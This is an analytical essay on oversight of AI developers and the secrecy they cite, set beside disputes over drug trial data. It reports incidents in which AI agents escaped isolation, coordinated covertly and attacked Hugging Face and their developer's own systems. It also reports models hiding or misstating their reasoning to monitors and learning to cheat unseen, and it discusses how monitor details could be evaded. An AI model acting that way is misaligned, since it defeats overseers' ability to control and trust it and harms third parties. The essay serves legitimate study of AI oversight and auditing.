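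These results may not apply to a rare disease, where a description might fit only one person in a country. Criminals could also use stolen data, which the testers could not. Staff of Novartis, whose division had sponsored the trial, co-wrote the paper with staff of the firm that anonymised the report, which had an interest in showing that its methods work. Most companies use less rigorous methods. According to figures that EMA published in 2018, companies had measured the risk numerically for only 10% of the sets of documents released under Policy 0070, and had relied on judgements such as "low" or "medium" for 61%.

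The evidence supports redacting study reports carefully but is too thin to support withholding them. Patient-by-patient data are more revealing, so many companies now share them through controlled-access schemes such as the Yale Open Data Access Project (YODA) and Vivli, a non-profit platform launched in 2018. *Sharing individual participant data* describes the usual procedure. A researcher submits a proposal, often to an independent scientific committee, and signs an agreement on how to use the data. She can then download the data or, in some cases, analyse them only inside a secure system.

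Companies that once resisted sharing trial data now share it. *Sex-based prognosis in industry-sponsored advanced solid tumor trials*, published in 2026, used data from nine companies, including Roche. This shows that companies can share even the most sensitive records with outsiders without publishing them. It does not prove that nobody has identified a patient, since the patient might never find out.

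The schemes have other weaknesses. *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's "Consultation on proposals for legislative changes"* notes that the company that produced the data can refuse a request made through Vivli. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* reports that some datasets took more than a year to arrive, and that Pfizer refused to share another because it thought the researchers' approach lacked scientific merit. A company is a poor judge of whether a request to check its own work has merit.

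### Did reanalysis frighten patients away?

The public-alarm argument depends on the medicine being useful, which is often what a reanalysis is meant to test. Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu* reported that when the Cochrane review appeared in 2014, Roche's UK medical director warned that its conclusions could have "serious public health implications". He was right to worry if Tamiflu saves lives, but if it only shortens symptoms by 17 hours, patients who go without it lose little and avoid some nausea.

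Neither the industry memo nor the refusals that Doshi and colleagues collected gave an example of reanalysis harming patients. Japan's 2007 scare over Tamiflu started with two reports of teenagers who fell while behaving abnormally, rather than with a reanalysis of trial data. *Oseltamivir Prescription and Regulatory Actions Vis-à-Vis Abnormal Behavior Risk in Japan* explains that the government then advised against giving the drug to patients aged 10 to 19, without firm evidence that it caused the behavior. Withholding trial data does not prevent this kind of alarm, and may make it harder to show that the alarm is mistaken.

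The case of statins, which lower cholesterol, better supports the argument for withholding trial data. In 2013 the BMJ published a critical reanalysis of statin trials that also greatly overstated how often the drugs cause side effects. Its authors later withdrew that claim. In 2016, researchers estimated in the same journal that more than 200,000 people in the UK had stopped taking statins after intense press coverage of the debate. Some of them probably needed the drugs. But the overstatement came from misreading a published study, so withholding trial data would not have prevented it.

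Bad analysis can therefore do harm, so it is reasonable to ask researchers for a published analysis plan and competent statistics. Withholding the data from everyone is much harder to justify, because it also stops competent researchers from correcting the bad analysis.

### What AI oversight lacks

The medicines disputes were easier to resolve because a regulator usually already held the documents. EMA could release Humira's study reports, and the Ombudsman could check the redactions, without AbbVie's cooperation. Where the regulator had not collected the full reports, as with some Tamiflu trials, researchers had to depend on the company.

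The standard format also helped, because a study report should contain a protocol, and a reviewer who does not find one knows that something is missing. Even so, the Cochrane reviewers did not realise at first that Roche's 3,200 pages were incomplete.

AI oversight mostly lacks both advantages. Developers run many of the safety tests themselves, keep the detailed records and largely choose what to show an assessor. They have no agreed standard for reporting misalignment, as Hochberg noted, so an assessor may not know which results to ask for. Governments could fix much of this by requiring developers to file complete test records in a standard format before releasing a model, and could decide later whether the records should be published.

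Two differences between drugs and AI would remain. Tamiflu was the same drug in 2014 as in 2009, so the data were still useful after a four-and-a-half-year fight. An AI company may replace its model within months, so an assessor who wins access after a long dispute may learn only about a system nobody uses any more. A report on how an AI model's safeguards failed might also help someone build a weapon, which a study report on a flu drug can't do.

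## AI developers: information described as too dangerous to publish

Some of the information AI developers withhold could help someone build a weapon. Much of the rest could help only a competitor, but developers have sometimes cited safety as the reason for withholding both kinds. Whether a safety claim is plausible depends on who could use the information and what they could do with it.

| What the developer withholds | Who could misuse it, and how | Would a summary or private access avoid the harm? |
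|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with a copy could train the safeguards out of the model | A summary is no substitute, but an evaluator can run tests on the developer's own computers without taking a copy |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Criminals could reuse the prompts and instructions that worked | Yes. The developer can publish scores and show reviewers the rest |
| Details of safeguards | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, could learn what the monitors miss | Mostly. The public can have a general description, but testers need the details |
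| Training methods | Rivals could copy them, and a hostile state could build a similar model without safeguards | Usually, if the reviewer doesn't also work for a rival |
| Raw model reasoning | Rivals could train their own models on it, and users could find dangerous material that the final answer left out | Private access would. A summary may omit exactly what an evaluator is looking for |
| Facts about internal use | Rivals could guess the company's plans | Yes, in nearly every case |

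The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but can't do either once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. The case is weakest for facts about internal use, because someone who learns, for example, that a model writes most of a company's code can't easily use that to hurt anyone.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) separates practices that shape a model's general behaviour from safeguards that catch particular violations. Disclosing that a company trains its model on written principles seldom reveals a weakness to attackers, but describing a monitor may reveal how to evade it. A developer that gives the same security reason for withholding both is probably exaggerating the risk of disclosing its training method.

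### GPT-2, GPT-4 and o1

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user typed. OpenAI published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full model because it feared people would mass-produce fake news and spam with it. Critics replied that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity, that academics could not study a model they did not have, and that anyone with enough money could rebuild it.

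Two researchers at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 in August 2019, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and put their copy online. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release can't explain much of that, since the Brown copy had been available for more than two months. But OpenAI had used the delay to give larger versions to outside research groups, and one of them, at the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's fear was reasonable but early, since spammers and propagandists did eventually use language models, though mostly later and better ones.

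OpenAI withheld more about GPT-4, in March 2023, and gave a vaguer reason. Its technical report gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. Researchers objected that they could not check the training data for bias or for questions from the tests GPT-4 had passed.

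The safety argument depended on the idea that withholding these details would make such a model much harder to build, but it proved to be little obstacle. Several rivals had matched GPT-4 within about a year, and in July 2024 Meta published the design and weights of a comparable model. The practice has continued anyway. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed for two models that Anthropic released in June 2026.

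OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote a long chain of reasoning before each answer but showed users only a summary. OpenAI said it wanted to read the raw reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating people. That required leaving the model free to write anything in its reasoning, and OpenAI did not want to show users text it had not trained the model to keep acceptable. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding the reasoning.

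The harm in this argument would come from OpenAI's own response to publication. If the public could see the model's reasoning, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model to keep it presentable, and the model might then stop writing down its real plans. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported evidence of this effect. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

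Developers who built products on o1 complained that they were paying for text they could not read. The monitoring argument also does not justify hiding the reasoning from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and by August 2025 OpenAI was letting METR read the reasoning of a later model, GPT-5. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model comparable to o1 that showed users its full reasoning, which weakened the idea that the public could not safely see such text. DeepSeek did show that OpenAI's commercial worry was well founded, because it trained much smaller models on R1's output and made them far better at mathematics.

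### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

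Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In June it added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had so far found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

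Anthropic withheld the model but published a 244-page model card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as the company's first for a model it had not released commercially. Anthropic also published technical details of some software flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One of them, which let an attacker crash any computer running the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

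For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had the same text in April. The secrecy is tied to a known endpoint, the repair of the flaw, much as the European Ombudsman wanted for redactions in drug reports. Until the document is published, outsiders cannot use the hash to check whether a flaw is as serious as Anthropic claims, and the hash does not force the company ever to publish.

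### Real danger or useful publicity?

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes the Mythos announcement as part of a routine of "scare, hype, release" that began with GPT-2, whose announcement several of Anthropic's future founders co-wrote. He adds that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement. In an earlier post, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, he argued that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did.

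Newport argues in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos's ability to find exploitable software flaws was not new, because Anthropic had already reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found over 500 of them. Outsiders could hardly judge how much the ability had improved while Mythos stayed private. Anthropic did release one comparison, in which Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, meaning Mythos failed about half as often.

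Anthropic's reply is that it was most worried by the model's ability to combine the flaws it found into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The best outside evidence on this comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute built a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6.

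The AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a network with no active defenders, where the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. That is less alarming than some of the press coverage, but many networks are small and weakly defended. Simon Willison, an independent developer with no product to sell here, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

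The end of the restriction is harder to defend than its start. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. Fable 5 passes risky questions about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

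An Anthropic manager told Fortune that the company had become more confident in its safeguards. Nolan (2026) also points out in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. Outsiders could not tell whether the engineers had finished their work that week or the company had lowered its standard.

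Within days the US government, citing national security, issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend both models. According to *Anthropic Says US Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company attributed the order to a possible way around the safeguards, which it called narrow, and said the same capability was widely available in other models. This is hard to reconcile with the company's April warning, although one narrow bypass may have unlocked far less than Mythos's full capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later.

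Google then similarly limited Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to vetted cybersecurity experts at the end of September and gave the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. It planned a wider release after hearing from the testers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on the access programme and on independent outside testing. Google also gets publicity from calling a model powerful, but it had no IPO to promote because it has been a listed company for two decades.

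Attackers have since used AI much as Anthropic predicted. In November Switzerland confirmed for the first time that hackers had used AI agents against targets there. Four of the five attacks succeeded, two of them on operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that criminals and state-backed hackers were using teams of AI agents to speed up their intrusions.

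The attacks make the warning look sensible, but they can't show whether nine weeks of restricted access prevented others. The flaws that partners found in that time are better evidence that the delay was useful, provided the partners fixed them. Anthropic said that fixing flaws had become the bottleneck.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also avoid releasing a model at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." For example, an unreleased model was behind the attack in which agents broke into Hugging Face. Customers and independent researchers also cannot scrutinize an unreleased model, so the public depends on what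 the developer reports.

Charnock and colleagues ask what that report should contain. They cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if the public can also use it. They sort the information into four categories and consider the risks of disclosing each.

| Category | What a developer might disclose | What could go wrong | Proposed remedy |
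|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models are ahead of public ones, for example at hacking | Rivals learn the company's strategy, or speed up their own research to keep pace | Publish rough or delayed figures and give regulators the exact ones |
| Usage | What work the models do, and for how long without supervision | Rivals copy the workflow, or regulators object to how little people check | Publish a general summary and give trusted reviewers the details |
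| Safety mitigations | Which monitors are in place, and how the company tested them | Attackers or misaligned models find the gaps, or poor results embarrass the company | Publish a redacted account and send reviewers the documents securely |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how the company responds to bad behaviour | The company reveals inadequate internal processes | Publish a summary and allow confidential reviews |

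They conclude that summaries and private reports can deal with most of these risks. They base this judgement on existing practice and on auditing in other industries, and did not measure how often private reports leak. Some of that practice is encouraging, though. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards, then fixed weaknesses the testers found. In both cases the developers showed outsiders the kind of detail that would be most dangerous to publish, and their defences improved as a result.

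A developer may not want to reveal that its safeguards are weak or that it has no protection for whistleblowers, and none of the remedies in the table removes that worry. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a private report limits the embarrassment but can't stop a regulator from finding the practices inadequate. This gives the developer a motive for secrecy, but it isn't a harm from disclosure, because finding inadequate practices is the regulator's job.

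A more defensible version of the worry is that a company that must publish everything it finds may stop looking closely at itself. The US Air Force similarly feared that airmen would say less to accident investigators if their statements became public. This supports private reporting, and Charnock and colleagues accept confidential reviews partly because confidentiality makes developers less averse to scrutiny. But if every unfavourable finding stays confidential, the public learns only that a review took place.

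The paper proposes four items for companies to disclose first if they find the whole list too burdensome. One is the share of changes to the company's training systems that a human expert reviews. This percentage would not help an attacker, so a company that called it too dangerous to publish would need to explain why.

Charnock and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because published frameworks leave a written record. A written record deters a developer only if someone can compare it with what happens inside the company. They acknowledge that without access to the models, nobody could check whether a developer was understating the risks. They also leave it to developers, for now, to decide what to publish and what to report privately.

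### What limited access costs an evaluator

A developer that shares only summaries and a chat window has still withheld a great deal. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what an evaluator can do with each kind of access:

- With *black-box access* she can send the model inputs and read its outputs.
- *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
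- *White-box access* covers the weights and internal calculations, so she can search systematically for inputs that cause failures, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it to see whether dangerous abilities lie dormant.
- *Outside-the-box access* covers the surrounding facts, such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

Black-box access is enough to prove that a model can do something. Three complete runs of a simulated attack show that Mythos can carry one out, regardless of what else the tester could see. Black-box access is much worse for proving that a model can't or won't do something, because nobody can try every input. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, an evaluator who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about three million to have a 95% chance of catching it. White-box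 methods can shorten the search because evaluators can use the model's internal calculations to find which changes to a prompt bring it closer to failure.

An evaluator with only black-box access also can't test the parts of a system separately. If she asks Fable 5 for help with hacking, for example, a filter will usually redirect the request to Opus 4.8, so she learns little about the more powerful model underneath. She can test whether the filter works, but not what would happen if someone got past it.

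Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying fault. The evaluator would then report an improvement that had not happened.

Developers can give evaluators deeper access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box access*, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on the developer's system but cannot copy the model. This removes most of the security case for limiting evaluators to a chat window, though the developer must still trust them with what they learn.

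More recent work has refined the 2024 argument. Simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues suggested that an evaluator needs deep access most when she distrusts the developer. She may now have to distrust the model as well. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to the people monitoring them. An evaluator who can read only a model's answers, or even its written reasoning, may therefore be misled.

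Some developers have responded by giving outsiders more access. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2026 METR carried out a joint assessment of the risks of using AI models internally, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it work with their strongest internal models. The four competitors thus found a way to give an outsider access to the systems they guard most closely, but they did so voluntarily, and any of them could refuse next time.

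## AI developers: setting the terms of an outside investigation

METR could examine four developers' strongest internal models because the developers invited it to. A company that invites an investigator can still control much of what she finds, without refusing anything she asks for. Suppose the company in the invented case relents and lets the auditor read its forty-page report. It gives her one afternoon, asks her to check only whether the tests followed the written plan, picks the two employees she may question, and edits her draft. Even if everything she publishes is true, the public still won't learn whether the safeguards work.

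OpenAI set terms for an outside investigation in the summer of 2026. The investigators published the terms with their findings, so outsiders can judge how much each term mattered.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and the internet. The agents got around both restrictions. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test would be graded. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

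OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible. A week later METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after such an incident, and the next day it agreed terms with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR went to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They had no legal power to demand anything, so they could only accept OpenAI's terms, bargain over them or stay away.

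| What OpenAI controlled | The terms | What lay outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and why | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remediation were adequate |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July | Unauthorised message boards since May, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| Time on site | Two days at first, extended to six | Leads that the investigators noticed too late to follow |
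| Data | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, and use of the model behind most of the attack |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Any power to require answers |
| Editing | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and allowed thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning | The exact wording of the other excerpts, of which the private report had more than seventy |
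| Future access | OpenAI decided whether to invite the investigators back | Any right to return |

### What the questions and dates left out

Six of the seven questions resembled ones on METR's list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It was worth asking because many of the agents were stuck on unsolvable tasks. But the agreement left out three other questions on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected.

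OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, a claim the investigators had no remit to check, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates are sensible for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they exclude earlier and later events that help explain how OpenAI lost control of its agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. Between 13 and 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's networks and gained full control of a research cluster.

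OpenAI published these events itself, on the same day as the investigators' report, but the exclusions prevented METR from checking OpenAI's account. For example, OpenAI wrote that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR could not check this claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The claim needed an outside assessor, which OpenAI itself has described as a protection against "self-confirmation". According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. That is some reassurance, though OpenAI chose those advisers too.

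The question about a wider pattern soon became important, because other researchers found that OpenAI's agents had also left nearly 20,000 posts on the German wiki forum and suggested that the company knew of this by June. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask why it had limited the investigators' data, whether it had denied them anything they requested, and whether it had told them about the German site. He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven, so the newspaper was roughly right about the data.

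Three people could not have investigated everything in two days, and they did better to answer a few questions well. This justifies the narrow scope given the time limit, but the time limit was also part of the terms.

### Two days that became six

For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. An investigator who sees only the records that match a company's idea of an incident is likely to confirm that idea. The investigators pointed out the gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI twice invited them back. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts from it, some of which the investigators had already seen.

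The extra visits let the investigators correct a mistake. They had thought a recurring word on the message board was the name of a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others.

The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them everything. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If OpenAI had held back the agents behind a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no transcript. The investigators estimated that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so a company could withhold agents and still pass the test, but only by removing the same agents from both sets. The test also could not detect agents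 that never used the board.

More time would not have let the investigators read every transcript themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

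Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model reading the record did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A rival company's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had an obvious reason not to send its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided that problem.

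The investigators could not pursue some leads after their visits ended. They discovered one of the agents' more ambitious experiments too late to learn its outcome. They added another episode to their account after leaving the building, when they could no longer check whether the agent had carried out its plan.

The outside investigators could not question the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Of the restrictions, this one has the most plausible safety reason, since the model had just broken into another company. A restriction that also binds the company's own researchers is less likely to be meant to keep outsiders away. But without the model, nobody could rerun the test under different conditions to see what the agents would have done.

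### What OpenAI could cut

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. These terms were less restrictive than those METR had accepted two months earlier. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the whole post about its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company with approval power can block opinions it dislikes, but a right to redact facts should not extend to the investigators' opinions.

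Wijk and colleagues marked several of the cuts and gave the reason for them as intellectual property:

- background on how the main model was trained and used;
- some figures, including details of how long the transcripts were;
- details of how often the agents' virtual computers reset, and how the agents studied this;
- all but thirty of the verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, when the private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100.

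It is easy to see why details of how the company trained its model were cut, since they could help a rival. It is less clear what a rival could learn from a hundred short excerpts but not from thirty. A hundred would be far too few to train a competing model on, so OpenAI may have feared that the wording would reveal something about its methods. The investigators paraphrased some of the remaining excerpts and marked where they weren't sure what the agent had meant, but readers couldn't interpret those passages for themselves.

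OpenAI gave a commercial reason for these redactions and let the investigators print it, so they are not examples of a company citing public safety to deflect oversight. Giving that reason was more candid than calling a trade secret a danger. The case therefore can't show whether OpenAI's safety claims are honest, but it does show that a company can greatly narrow an investigation without making any. The limits on questions, dates and time affected what the public learned more than the redactions did, and an evaluator who tested only the stated reasons for redactions would have missed those limits.

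The transcripts recorded working methods for breaking into computer systems, so publishing them in full could have helped criminals. That would have been a good safety reason to withhold them from the public, but OpenAI showed the investigators more than a thousand of them unredacted.

At the front of their report, the investigators included a *redaction summary statement* assuring readers that they had flagged every important cut. If OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and refused to let them describe it, they would have had to admit this in the statement. OpenAI could still have hidden the information, but readers would have known that something was missing.

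The statement covers only information that the investigators knew and OpenAI removed. It does not cover records they never saw or questions they had agreed not to ask. They were able to disclose those limits separately because OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms. That clause may have been the most valuable one in the agreement, since without it readers might have mistaken a study of one week for a study of the whole affair.

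A developer can also influence a report without redacting it. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Many such changes are harmless, and a company often knows when an outsider has misunderstood its systems. But readers can't tell when a sentence has been softened, as they can when text is blacked out or a note marks a cut.

### The next invitation

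METR did not take payment for the investigation, but it did receive free computing worth $400,000. It could probably have managed without this, since it had announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it could not have obtained the transcripts from anyone else.

Wijk and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

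Even an unselfish and courageous investigator can be influenced in this way. Suppose she thinks one more investigation would be worth 50 times as much to the public as one blunt sentence in her present report, and that the sentence would reduce her chance of another invitation by three percentage points. Keeping the sentence would gain the public one unit of value but lose it an expected 1.5, so she cuts it for the public's sake. She may cut the next sentence for the same reason, without the company threatening her or even asking.

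Readers know which way this pressure would bias the report, but not by how much. It probably affected tone and emphasis more than facts, and the report still included damaging findings, such as that hundreds of agents knowingly attacked another company. Admitting the pressure also makes the report more trustworthy than one by investigators who felt the same pressure without disclosing it. But METR probably can't remove the pressure by itself, because it would face the same choice in every investigation that depends on an invitation.

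Two experts quoted by Common Dreams complained mainly that an outside investigation could happen only if OpenAI agreed to it. As far as they knew, the only people who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and draw on the expertise of specialists such as METR.

METR's defence is that its access was unusually good. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, greatly increased the investigators' computing allowance, answered their questions during a busy period, and let them return when they reported gaps. Wijk and colleagues called this an excellent precedent. The defence is convincing on the question of what the agents did and why, and few outsiders have had comparable records of a serious AI incident. But it does not address the criticism about scope, because no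 amount of data on one week of the agents' behaviour could establish whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May.

A limited investigation can also help a company resist a broader one. In August Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release logs of its recent security incidents. The company referred him to several documents, including METR and Redwood's assessment. Casar called the reply insufficient because he still did not have the logs. If OpenAI meant that outsiders had already read the transcripts, it had a fair point, but those outsiders had agreed to leave out several questions a legislator would ask. The privacy association IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley also planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. Unlike METR, Congress can issue a subpoena if it finds the answers unsatisfactory.

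### The dismissal of three researchers

News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response to the incident. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

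The three replied with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and with separate posts. Their accounts differ a good deal from one another.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni added that the company was still working out its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them as they then stood.

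Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

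OpenAI disputes this. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Tech Times UK's early article *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three researchers deny leaking information for a press article about a model design that would be harder to monitor. They also wrote that nobody at the company had ever raised with them a rumoured allegation about a memo to the board.

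OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the researchers broke, what information was involved, who received it or whether anyone was harmed. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to say little about former employees, and it needs to be able to punish real breaches, partly because it won't admit auditors if it can't control what information leaves the company. The researchers also have an interest in presenting their conduct as normal. Korbak's account and OpenAI's denial could both be true. The company might have objected to something he passed to METR, or to how he passed it, without objecting to METR's investigation. If Wang's account is accurate, her case had nothing to do with outside auditors, so a single explanation may not fit all three cases.

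Whoever is right, employees may become less open with future auditors. The investigators relied on conversations with OpenAI's researchers to understand how the company had assembled the data. An employee who has just seen METR's main contact lose his job, and doesn't know which rule the contact broke, has reason to answer an auditor's questions briefly or pass them to a lawyer. The auditor would have no way of knowing what the employee left out. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing the rules that now apply, without disclosing anything about the three.

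Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and the three researchers urged the company to keep that promise. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its staff and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misbehaving AI and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR was therefore still publishing critical work about OpenAI after the dismissals, but the testing may have taken place before them, so it is weak evidence of what access evaluators have had since. Employee-like access would give evaluators more time and probably more data, but employees would still need to know what they may tell evaluators. The three researchers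 asked OpenAI to state this clearly.

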